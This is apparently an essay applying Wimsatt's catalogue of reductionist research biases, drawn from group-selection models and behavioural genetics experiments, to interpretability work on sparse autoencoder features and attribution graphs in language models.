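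They also tried random directions in BERT's activation space. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the lists of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. So an easily labelled list is weak evidence that the direction means anything in particular. The researchers attribute the patterns partly to geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, with similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

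The labels given to sparse autoencoder features can be unreliable too, although these features were supposed to be cleaner units than neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features from a single dictionary, all with coffee-related labels, on groups of words chosen to fit each label. Every feature responded to every group, and none responded much more strongly to its own, so the labels did not distinguish the five features.

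### Random seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a seed. If features belonged to the language model alone, a second autoencoder with a different seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity.

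A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Both the encoder direction, which detects the feature, and the decoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation, had to meet this threshold. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger dictionaries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

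Some of the features that failed to reappear had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. An accurate label therefore doesn't show that a feature will appear in another dictionary.

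The situation is better than these percentages suggest, because the features that reappear matter more than those that don't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature of a given autoencoder. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

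The unstable features still reflect some structure in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features occupy nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run, but each run divides it up differently, so the seed helps determine the individual directions that researchers label. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic labels could still score well on this untrained model, so a good score didn't show that the model had learned anything.

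Stability also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Many recent experiments use TopK autoencoders, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features in its dictionary. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three seeds at each of three values of k. At k = 64, about 64% of features had matches in the dictionaries from both other seeds. The figure was 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

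We therefore can't call a feature stable without saying what kind of autoencoder found it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features at similar sparsity, but it captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK version.

### Splitting and composition

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features in a more orderly way. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites a single "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of 1 million features that is split into two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million.

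A split does not make the original label wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and whether a single "starts with L" feature would be better depends on what someone wants to study. They counted a split when adding another feature to a simple classifier made the classifier clearly better at recognising a first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this measure.

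Larger dictionaries split old features, but they also capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the model's activations. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, and these could replace the corresponding features in it.

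Some features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for combinations such as "blue square". The larger one then needs only one active feature per object instead of two, which training for sparsity encourages. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into components that included science, famous people, German things, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

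### Absorption

Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting, because it makes a label that looks right fail without warning. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short". On the token "short", the model's activation contains s + t. A dictionary with features s and t reconstructs this with both features active, while a dictionary with features s and s + t reconstructs it equally well with only the second active. If s and t have length 1 and are at right angles, and the autoencoder rescales s + t to length 1, the total feature activation falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short" even though the word starts with S.

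Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Feature 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its detections are right with how many cases it catches, was 0.81. It was inactive on "short", and feature 1085 was active instead. Ablating 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, 1085 carried the information that 6510 is labeled as carrying.

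The researchers found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had released. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has a dominant effect.

### The rest of the model

Knowing what activates a feature doesn't tell us what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore scores a feature's relation to the input separately from its relation to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to compare labels based on activating texts with labels based on the words a feature promotes. The first kind did better on tests of what activates a feature, and the second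 on tests of its effect on the output, by margins of up to 15–30%. Combining them gave the best results on both.

The gap seems to widen late in the network. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested labels at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. At 90% depth, the labels still scored above 80% at predicting what would activate a feature, but their score for predicting its effect on the output was the lowest of the five. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption after layer 17, because attention had by then moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablating features at the original word had little effect. A feature at that word could still be correctly labeled "starts with S" without having much influence on the answer.

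### Relations that hold still

As Lewontin allows, a relation can safely be treated as a property if it stays constant over the range of interest. If A's values were 10 and 20 and B's were 16 and 26, B would have an advantage of 6 in both environments, so studies in either one would agree and the mix of environments wouldn't affect the estimate. Lewontin objects that people assume such additivity without evidence, or infer it from a narrow range of environments in which an interaction would hardly show.

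Many features also persist when the dictionary around them changes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activations as sparse sums of a fixed set of features. They prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries of increasing size should recover the most common features first and keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector instead of continuing it, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% had matches in all five larger sizes. Broad features that disappeared as the dictionary grew sometimes came back when it grew further, so splitting may sometimes be temporary.

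Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data. These results count strongly against the idea that features are artefacts of a particular dictionary. Any given feature could still be one, since at least 41% of the features in each pair were not shared, and figures for embedding models may not carry over to models that generate text.

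Even if a feature's direction recurs, its label may be wrong. In a small simulation of absorption, Chanin and colleagues found that the broad feature had exactly the right decoder direction but was inactive whenever the narrower one was active. This would be a perfect match in a comparison of decoder directions, such as the one Gerasimov and colleagues used. Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens, and they mostly were, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64. That makes a chance resemblance unlikely, but matched features in two dictionaries could still both fail to activate on the same word, such as "short".

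### Does the bias recur?

Descriptive localization meets the test for recurrence. In genetics, people ranked genotypes or divided up causes using one set of environments, and norms of reaction showed that the effects they had attributed to the genotype depended on its surroundings. In interpretability, the clearest case is absorption. A researcher who labels feature 6510 from its top examples concludes that it detects words that start with S. Checking more words reveals the error, and the ablations show that the label attributes another feature's effects to feature 6510. The BERT neurons also meet the test, because a label based on one collection of texts gave them a single meaning that other collections contradicted.

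The seed experiments support the narrower conclusion that treating every feature in a dictionary as a distinct part of the model gives too much weight to the unstable ones, because the seed partly determines their directions and each has little effect. Careful researchers already avoid this. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that it lists the features the model truly uses, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing its size to suit the task. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features, which assumes that there is one correct list. Nobody has counted how often published labels depend on this assumption.

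Feature splitting does not count as a case of this bias, because a broad label and several narrow ones can all be correct. The mismatch between inputs and outputs doesn't count yet either. It shows that labels are incomplete, but a feature may affect the output more or less than its label suggests. The mismatch would count only if someone showed that labels based on inputs usually overstate what features do.

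## Simplifying the surroundings before the system

Descriptive localization distorts how researchers describe a system, and three other biases in Wimsatt's catalogue affect how they model it. In contextual simplification, they describe the system in detail but treat its environment as uniform, constant or random. In modelling localization, they look for causes only inside the system. In generalization, they add detail only to the inside of a crude model.

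These habits often work. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* describes a hypothetical biologist who studies daily rhythms with a model that includes how bright the sky is at each moment, but not that brightness follows a 24-hour cycle. The biologist would search inside the organism for the source of the rhythm, which the post treats as a mistake. But many organisms keep a rhythm of about 24 hours even in constant darkness, because they have an internal clock that daylight sets. A biologist who looked inside could have found that clock.

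### Twelve models with shared assumptions

In biology, a trait is altruistic if it lowers its bearer's fitness but benefits other members of its group. Altruists leave fewer offspring than the selfish members of their own group, but a group with many altruists may grow faster or last longer than a group with few. Altruism spreads by group selection if the advantage of altruistic groups outweighs the disadvantage of altruists within each group.

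V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed in 1962 that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not run out of food. George Williams replied in 1966 that biologists should explain an adaptation by the simplest form of selection that suffices. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, points out that anyone who follows this rule will invoke group selection only when every lower-level explanation fails. Most leading theorists came to doubt that group selection mattered much. Nearly all the mathematical models supported this doubt, because group selection worked in them only under conditions that seemed too extreme to be common.

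John Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964 is a simple example. One male and one female mouse found each haystack. If a haystack contains both kinds of mice, the selfish ones displace the altruists completely, but a purely altruistic haystack produces 1 + b times as many mice as a selfish one. At harvest all the mice scatter into the field, mix, and pair at random to found the next year's haystacks. If P is the share of haystacks that are altruistic this year, next year's share is

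P′ = [P(1 + b) / (1 + bP)]²

The expression in square brackets is the share of altruists among the scattered mice. It is squared because both founders have to be altruists. With b = 1 and P = 0.5, altruists make up two-thirds of the mice, but both founders are altruists in only 44% of the new haystacks, and the altruists' share keeps falling every year.

Maynard Smith also calculated that if the mice don't mix completely, and 80% of the altruists pair only with other altruists, the share of altruistic haystacks rises from 50% to 62%. He and Wynne-Edwards disagreed about how animals live, which they could not settle with mathematics. Maynard Smith thought that species are rarely divided so thoroughly. Wynne-Edwards answered that most ecologists find divided populations normal, and gave the example of trout that spawn in the stream where they hatched.

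In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve models of group selection and found five assumptions that were common among them:

1. A single gene controls the trait.
2. All groups send migrants into one mixed pool, and the founders of new groups come from this pool at random.
3. Groups differ in how long they last, but not in how many new groups they produce.
4. Groups come to differ mainly through chance changes in gene frequency.
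5. Selection among individuals works against selection among groups.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, reports that every model made at least three of these assumptions and five made all of them. All five assumptions are unrealistic, and each one weakens group selection. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so hostility can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt concludes that the modellers shared a systematic bias, which he traces to reductionist heuristics combined with a habit of seeing a group as a collection of individuals rather than as a thing with its own structure and offspring.

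The mixed pool, which biologists call the migrant pool, fits this diagnosis best. If the system under study is a gene or an individual, the way the population divides into groups is part of the environment, and a migrant pool makes that environment as uniform as possible. Wimsatt remarks that contextual simplification often "legislates higher-level systems out of existence". A migrant pool model still contains groups, but a group's descendants resemble it no more than they resemble any other group.

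The other assumptions fit less well. Assuming that a single gene controls each trait simplifies the inside of the organism, which is the opposite of what contextual simplification predicts, unless the gene is the system and the rest of the genome is its surroundings. Modellers may have assumed that individual and group selection conflict just because of the question they were asking. A trait that also benefits the individuals that have it can spread without group selection, so its spread is poor evidence that group selection matters.

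The modellers also didn't work independently. Several of the later models elaborated Maynard Smith's, and may have inherited its assumptions along with its structure. Wimsatt calls it radically improbable that so many models would share such assumptions by coincidence, but the agreement is much less surprising if later models copied an earlier one. Copying doesn't explain why hardly anyone objected to the assumptions before Wade. Reductionist habits are a more plausible explanation for that than for the shared assumptions.

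### The migrant pool in numbers

Suppose that there are two equally large groups, with altruist frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. They give rise to many new groups, each with ten haploid founders. (A haploid organism has one copy of each gene, so each founder is simply altruistic or selfish.)

If the founders come from a migrant pool, the pool has an altruist frequency of 0.5. The frequencies in the new groups differ only because ten random draws don't always contain five altruists. The variance between groups is

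0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025

In a propagule pool, all the founders of a new group come from the same parent group. Chance again makes the new groups differ, but they also inherit the difference between their parents. Each parent group is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so

0.3² + (0.2 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.09 + 0.016 = 0.106

This is more than four times the variance under the migrant pool. To see why it matters, let an individual's expected number of offspring be

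w = 1 − c·a + b·g

Here a is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish individual, c is the cost of altruism, g is the share of altruists in the individual's group, and b is the benefit of living in a group made up entirely of altruists. The altruist frequency in the whole population then changes in one generation by

(b·V_B − c·V_T) / w̄

V_B is the variance between groups, V_T is the total variance among individuals (0.25 when half of them are altruists), and w̄ is the average number of offspring. Every altruist loses c, so c is multiplied by the total variance. But altruists receive more of the benefit than selfish individuals do only to the extent that altruists live together, which V_B measures.

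| | V_B | Change with b = 4, c = 1 | New altruist frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant pool | 0.025 | (0.10 − 0.25) / 2.5 = −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Propagule pool | 0.106 | (0.424 − 0.25) / 2.5 = +0.07 | 0.57 |

The costs and benefits are the same in both rows, so whether altruism spreads depends only on where the founders come from. The migrant pool rules out real altruism in this example. The condition b·V_B > c·V_T becomes b/10 > c, where b/10 is the share of the benefit that returns to the altruist, so the trait can spread only if it gives the individual that has it a net benefit.

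The gap also widens over time. A migrant pool erases the differences between groups each time new groups form, so the variance never builds up. With a propagule pool and no selection, the variance would go from 0.106 to 0.120 in the next round and keep rising. Goodnight gives this as one of the two most important reasons experiments on group selection found larger effects than the models predicted. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* states the general rule that the response to group selection is proportional to a measure of the genetic differences among populations.

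*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* compares the migrant pool to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring average their parents' traits. R. A. Fisher showed in 1930 that blending would remove the variation that selection needs. The migrant pool is an extreme case of blending, because every new group in effect has all the old groups as parents.

### Wade's beetles

Wade also tested group selection directly, in an experiment on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* published in 1976. The trait was the number of adults in a population after 37 days, which is long enough for an egg to become an adult. Wade set up four treatments of 48 populations, with 16 adults in each population, and chose the founders of the next generation differently in each treatment:

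- **High selection.** Wade took the population with the most adults and divided it into as many new populations of 16 as possible, then did the same with the next largest, until there were 48 again.
- **Low selection.** The procedure was the same but started from the smallest population.
- **No group selection.** Each population supplied 16 adults for one new population, so only selection among individuals and chance could change the trait.
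- **Random selection.** Wade picked populations at random and divided them up, as a control for the effects of dividing some populations and discarding others.

By the third generation, the high populations had on average over 40 more adults than those without group selection, and the low populations had about 30 fewer. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports averages of 178 adults in the high populations and 20 in the low ones after nine rounds of selection. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, which can benefit the cannibal while shrinking the population. So selection among individuals may well have opposed the increase in the high populations, but group selection was strong enough to produce it anyway.

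Goodnight lists twelve other laboratory studies, on beetles, rats, chickens, the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and communities of microbes, and all of them detected a significant response to group selection.

Wade's experiment can't show how much of the effect came from avoiding a migrant pool, because he founded each new population from a single parent population in all four treatments. Goodnight's other main explanation is that a population's size depends partly on interactions between genes and between individuals. Selection among groups can act on these interactions, but selection among individuals mostly can't, and nearly all the models left them out. The calculation above shows that a migrant pool can reverse the outcome by itself, but not that it accounts for the whole difference between the models and the beetles.

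Controls matter in such experiments. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* reports an attempt to breed better cereals by selecting whole plots. The experiment had no control lines that started from the same plants and went through the same generations without group selection, so the researchers could not draw strong conclusions about what caused the changes in yield. Wade's experiment had two controls of this kind.

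We can't tell from Wade's beetles how often group selection happens in nature, because he decided which populations would reproduce. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour it: small groups of closely related individuals that rarely exchange migrants, with whole groups dying out. It adds that most biologists think this combination is rare. Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013) write in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies* that how often selection acts on groups is still one of the main points in dispute.

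The models could therefore have been biased and still have reached a true conclusion. Wimsatt calls the conclusion incorrect, but laboratory experiments cannot establish that. They do show that the conclusion did not follow from the models, because it relied on assumptions that made group selection weak from the start. To find out whether group selection is weak in a given species, biologists have to measure how much its groups differ and where the founders of new groups come from.

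### The reply from kin selection

William Hamilton had proposed another explanation of altruism in 1964. According to Hamilton's rule, an altruistic trait spreads if

cost / benefit < r

where r is the relatedness between the altruist and the individuals it helps. This is kin selection, and many biologists saw it as an alternative that made group selection unnecessary.

In *Social semantics* (2007), Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued that kin selection and the newer models of group selection are mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same process. On this view, any experiment in which group selection works is also one in which kin selection works. They preferred the language of kin selection because it is usually easier to apply to particular species, and because people had used "group selection" to mean several different things. But they rejected the older idea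 that animals generally act for the good of their group.

Goodnight agrees that the two are closely connected but concludes instead that Hamilton's relatedness is, more generally, the proportion of the variance that lies between groups, and that common ancestry is only one thing that can raise it.

The example of the two groups illustrates the equivalence. In a migrant pool, the relatedness between an altruist and the other founders is 0. In a propagule pool it is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. With b = 4 and c = 1, the altruist gets back 0.4, so its net cost is 0.6, and the other nine members gain 3.6 in total. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.17, which is between 0 and 0.36. Hamilton's rule therefore gives the same result as the earlier calculation, that altruism spreads with a propagule pool and declines with a migrant pool.

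The reply does not justify the migrant-pool assumption. In terms of kin selection, the assumption is that members of a new group are no more related to each other than to anyone else in the population, which is just as questionable. But the reply does weaken Wimsatt's broader diagnosis. Many of the biologists who dismissed group selection took relatives very seriously, and relatives are part of an individual's surroundings. Kin selection gave these biologists a good way to model the social environment, though they did not call it that, so they neglected only part of the environment.

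### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Interpretability researchers also have to choose what to describe in detail and what to hold fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, makes this choice unusually explicit. It presents a method for tracing how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token through features instead of whole heads and layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), published at the same time, uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

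MLP blocks are hard to trace through because they are nonlinear, meaning the effect of one input depends on the others. So the researchers trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Swapping the MLP blocks for the transcoder gives a replacement model.

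A replacement model is only an approximation of the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a more exact version, which they call a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They freeze every attention pattern at its recorded value. Each head then takes information from the same tokens, in the same proportions, whatever happens elsewhere.
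3. They freeze the normalization factors too. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, and this divisor normally changes whenever the stream does.
4. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's.

With these quantities fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature s has strength aₛ on this prompt, its contribution to feature t is

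aₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ is a constant for the prompt. The attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They report that they can remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

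In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones inside Haiku itself, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone, because the intervention changed the original model's answer.

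The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had no active features. The error terms would then contain the whole output of every MLP block, and the graph would explain nothing about the blocks.

### What a frozen graph cannot show

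Freezing the attention patterns hides why each head attended where it did. Those reasons make up most of the explanation of GPT-2 small's circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John, because the circuit produces the right name by directing attention away from "John".

Suppose, for illustration, that a name mover head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and that each unit of attention adds 1 to the logit of the name. The head then contributes 0.7 to the logit lead of "Mary" over "John". Without the signal that "John" has occurred twice, it would attend equally to both names, say 0.45 each, and contribute nothing to the lead. The signal is therefore responsible for the entire 0.7. But a graph with frozen attention traces the 0.7 back to the two names and shows no effect of the signal through this head. Removing the signal in the local replacement model would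 leave the attention at 0.8 and 0.1, so the head would still favour "Mary".

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with an example. A prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information went from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that word.

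The error terms leave a different gap because they have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there. The graph also omits inactive features. If a model answers because something switched off a feature for declining to answer, that feature does not appear, and researchers have to compare several prompts to find it.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a measured rate of correct explanations. They also warn that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only part of what the model does.

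This looks a lot like contextual simplification. The transcoder for Haiku uses 30 million features to describe what the MLP blocks compute, while the graph treats attention as a constant that needs no explanation. Attention is inside the model, but it counts as surroundings here because the system the graph analyses is the set of MLP features.

The researchers had a good reason to freeze attention, because it makes the effects linear and the graph possible. They also said openly what they lost by doing so. The modellers of group selection had similar practical reasons for using a migrant pool, since a single pool leaves only one gene frequency to track.

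### Bringing attention back

Anthropic researchers soon worked on the gap. Harish Kamath and colleagues (July 2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens, one that is looking for information (the query) and one that may supply it (the key). If the activations at both tokens are sums of features, then apart from bias and error terms the score is

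score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token, and mᵢⱼ is a number that depends on the head's weights and the two feature directions. A large term means this pair of features helped draw the head's attention to the key token.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the features for "Aunt" at the end of the text match features at "Sally" that represent a name following "Aunt". This match explains how the model finds the right word, which the original graph could not explain. The researchers also identified which attention heads carried each connection in the graph.

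This only partly fixes the problem. The model turns scores into an attention pattern by comparing the scores of all the available tokens, so a head may attend to a token because the alternatives scored low. A breakdown of that token's own score won't show this. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head. Whatever the features fail to capture still ends up in an error term.

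This episode is evidence that the researchers avoided one-sided generalization. Researchers with that bias would have responded to uninformative graphs by training ever larger transcoders. Larger transcoders reduce the error terms, but they cannot explain attention patterns that the method has frozen. The researchers identified this problem in their first paper and published a partial solution about four months later. Theorists of group selection took much longer, with Wade's review coming fourteen years after the haystack model.

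### Parts that fit separately

Articulation-of-parts coherence is the bias of trusting that findings about parts studied separately will still hold when the parts are combined. Goodnight describes a 1990 experiment that shows how badly this assumption can fail. The experiment applied selection to whole small communities of two flour beetle species, *T. castaneum* and *T. confusum*, for the population size or emigration rate of one of the species.

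Every trait responded to selection. When Goodnight measured each species alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When Goodnight paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration rate came back, but the differences in population size did not. Selection had changed how the two evolved populations affected each other's size, and this effect appeared only when both evolved populations were together. A biologist who studied the species one at a time and added up the results would have concluded that selection had no effect.

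The replacement model is a similar test for a language model. During training, the transcoder always reads the original model's activations and learns to predict the outputs of the original MLP blocks. When it replaces those blocks, its later features read a residual stream altered by its own earlier errors. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model on varied prompts, and its most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time.

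Small errors are enough to produce this result. For example, if each of 18 layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same in only 0.96¹⁸, or about 48%, of cases. Real errors are not independent and can cancel out or compound, so researchers have to run the recombined model to see how it behaves. Wimsatt credits Jeffrey Schank with suggesting computer simulation as a check on this bias in biology, though Schank doubts that simulation will always be realistic enough. Interpretability researchers are better off because they can run the recombined model itself and compare it with the original.

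The local replacement model loses this check because it is built to match the original model exactly. It corrects every layer with an error term taken from the original run, so mistakes can't build up on the prompt it was made for. They can build up again when someone changes a feature, because the error terms still come from the original run. Testing a graph therefore requires interventions in the original model.

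### Applying the test for recurrence

In genetics, the migrant-pool assumption meets the conditions for a biased simplification. Modellers treated the population's structure as uniform, which led them to give too much weight to selection among individuals. Experiments with a different structure found much stronger group selection than the models predicted. The main uncertainty is how much of the discrepancy came from the migrant pool and how much from the other assumptions.

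In interpretability, contextual simplification meets the first condition, since frozen attention is a simplification of the same kind. It doesn't clearly meet the others. When Kamath and colleagues stopped treating attention as given, they filled a gap that Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged. Showing that the bias had misled anyone would require a published graph that attributes an effect to a feature, and evidence that the effect depended on the model's attention patterns. A reader who treats a graph as a complete explanation could easily make this error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

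The case for articulation-of-parts coherence is stronger. In both fields, researchers studied parts under conditions that differed from those in the whole, and recombining the parts revealed something the separate studies had missed. Anyone who judged the transcoder only by how well it predicted the MLP outputs would have overrated its features. The method makes this error easy, but Ameisen and colleagues avoided it by testing the recombined parts and reporting the disappointing result.

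This evidence doesn't show that modelling localization or one-sided generalization has a counterpart in interpretability. Researchers use attribution graphs to look for causes inside the model, but nobody has shown that the real causes of the behaviours these graphs explain lie outside it. The work on attention counts against one-sided generalization.

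## Holding the surroundings constant in experiments

A biologist whose model treats the environment as uniform can still discover the mistake by running experiments in different environments. Five of the biases in Wimsatt's catalogue make this discovery less likely by affecting what researchers measure, what they vary and which systems they study.

In focused observation, researchers don't record environmental variables, and in environmental control they hold them constant. Locality of testing means testing a theory only with small disturbances, only in the laboratory, or only on specially bred model organisms. Abstractive reification means recording only what all cases have in common, and behavioural regularity means preferring systems that behave predictably.

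All five are also good technique. A geneticist who lets temperature, diet and handling vary freely may need thousands of animals to detect an effect that fifty would show under constant conditions. But reporting the effect without stating those conditions is misleading.

### Why a constant environment looks irrelevant

The standard advice for experimenters, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is to change one factor at a time and keep everything else the same. Wimsatt points out that reductionists apply this advice unevenly. They vary the system's internal factors in turn but always keep its environment the same. The system then seems not to depend on its environment, although nobody has varied the environment to check.

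If someone grows 100 plants at exactly 20°C, temperature cannot account for any of the differences in their height. The correlation between height and temperature is undefined rather than zero, because calculating it involves dividing by the standard deviation of temperature, which is zero. A reader who sees no effect of temperature in the results could easily conclude that temperature doesn't affect height, when the experiment didn't test this.

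Failing to record the environment causes a different problem, because it hides how a part's effect varies with the environment. In the earlier model, a part's effect on the outcome is a + c·e, with a = 1 and c = 2. If the environment e is +1 in half the trials and −1 in the other half, strengthening the part by one unit raises the outcome by 3 when e is +1 and lowers it by 1 when e is −1. Someone who didn't record e would see an average effect of 1 and a lot of scatter. More trials would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal that the effect wasn't 1 in any trial.

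Locality of testing can mislead even someone who varies the conditions. Suppose an animal population returns to 100 whenever it falls to a number above 20, but dies out if it falls below 20. An ecologist who removes 10 animals, and later 20, will see the population recover both times and may conclude that it regulates itself. Wimsatt gives the similar example of studies that stay too close to one equilibrium to detect another. He adds that local testing is not peculiar to reductionists, unless they use it to avoid studying variation in the environment.

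Abstractive reification can divide neighbouring fields. Wimsatt cites the biologist Rudolf Raff's observation that evolutionary geneticists study how genes vary within a species, while developmental geneticists study only genes that do not vary within it. Each group lacks the data needed to connect its results with the other's.

### The same mice in three laboratories

By the 1990s many neuroscientists were breeding mice with a single disabled gene and comparing their behaviour with that of normal mice. Laboratories that supposedly used the same strain often got conflicting results, and according to *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies*, researchers hoped to solve this by standardizing their methods. They also tended to assume that any remaining differences were harmless. According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour* page, they assumed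 that a different laboratory might change the average score on a test but not the pattern of differences among strains.

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested this by studying eight strains at the same time in three laboratories. Most were inbred strains, whose members are nearly identical genetically, and one was a null mutant, in which a particular gene does not work. The laboratories used the same apparatus and test protocols and matched many features of the mice's surroundings. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* lists the six behaviours they measured:

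- activity in an open enclosure
- exploration of an elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two open and two walled arms
- balance on a rotating rod
- swimming to a visible platform
- the increase in activity after an injection of cocaine
- preference for alcohol over tap water.

Each laboratory also compared mice that had arrived by post with mice reared on site, in case the journey mattered.

The strains differed markedly in every behaviour, and so did the laboratories in several. The laboratory had a strong effect on activity in the open enclosure, on exploration of the maze and on body weight, with effect sizes between 0.157 and 0.327. (The measure, partial omega squared, is roughly the share of the variance that a factor explains once the other factors have been set aside.)

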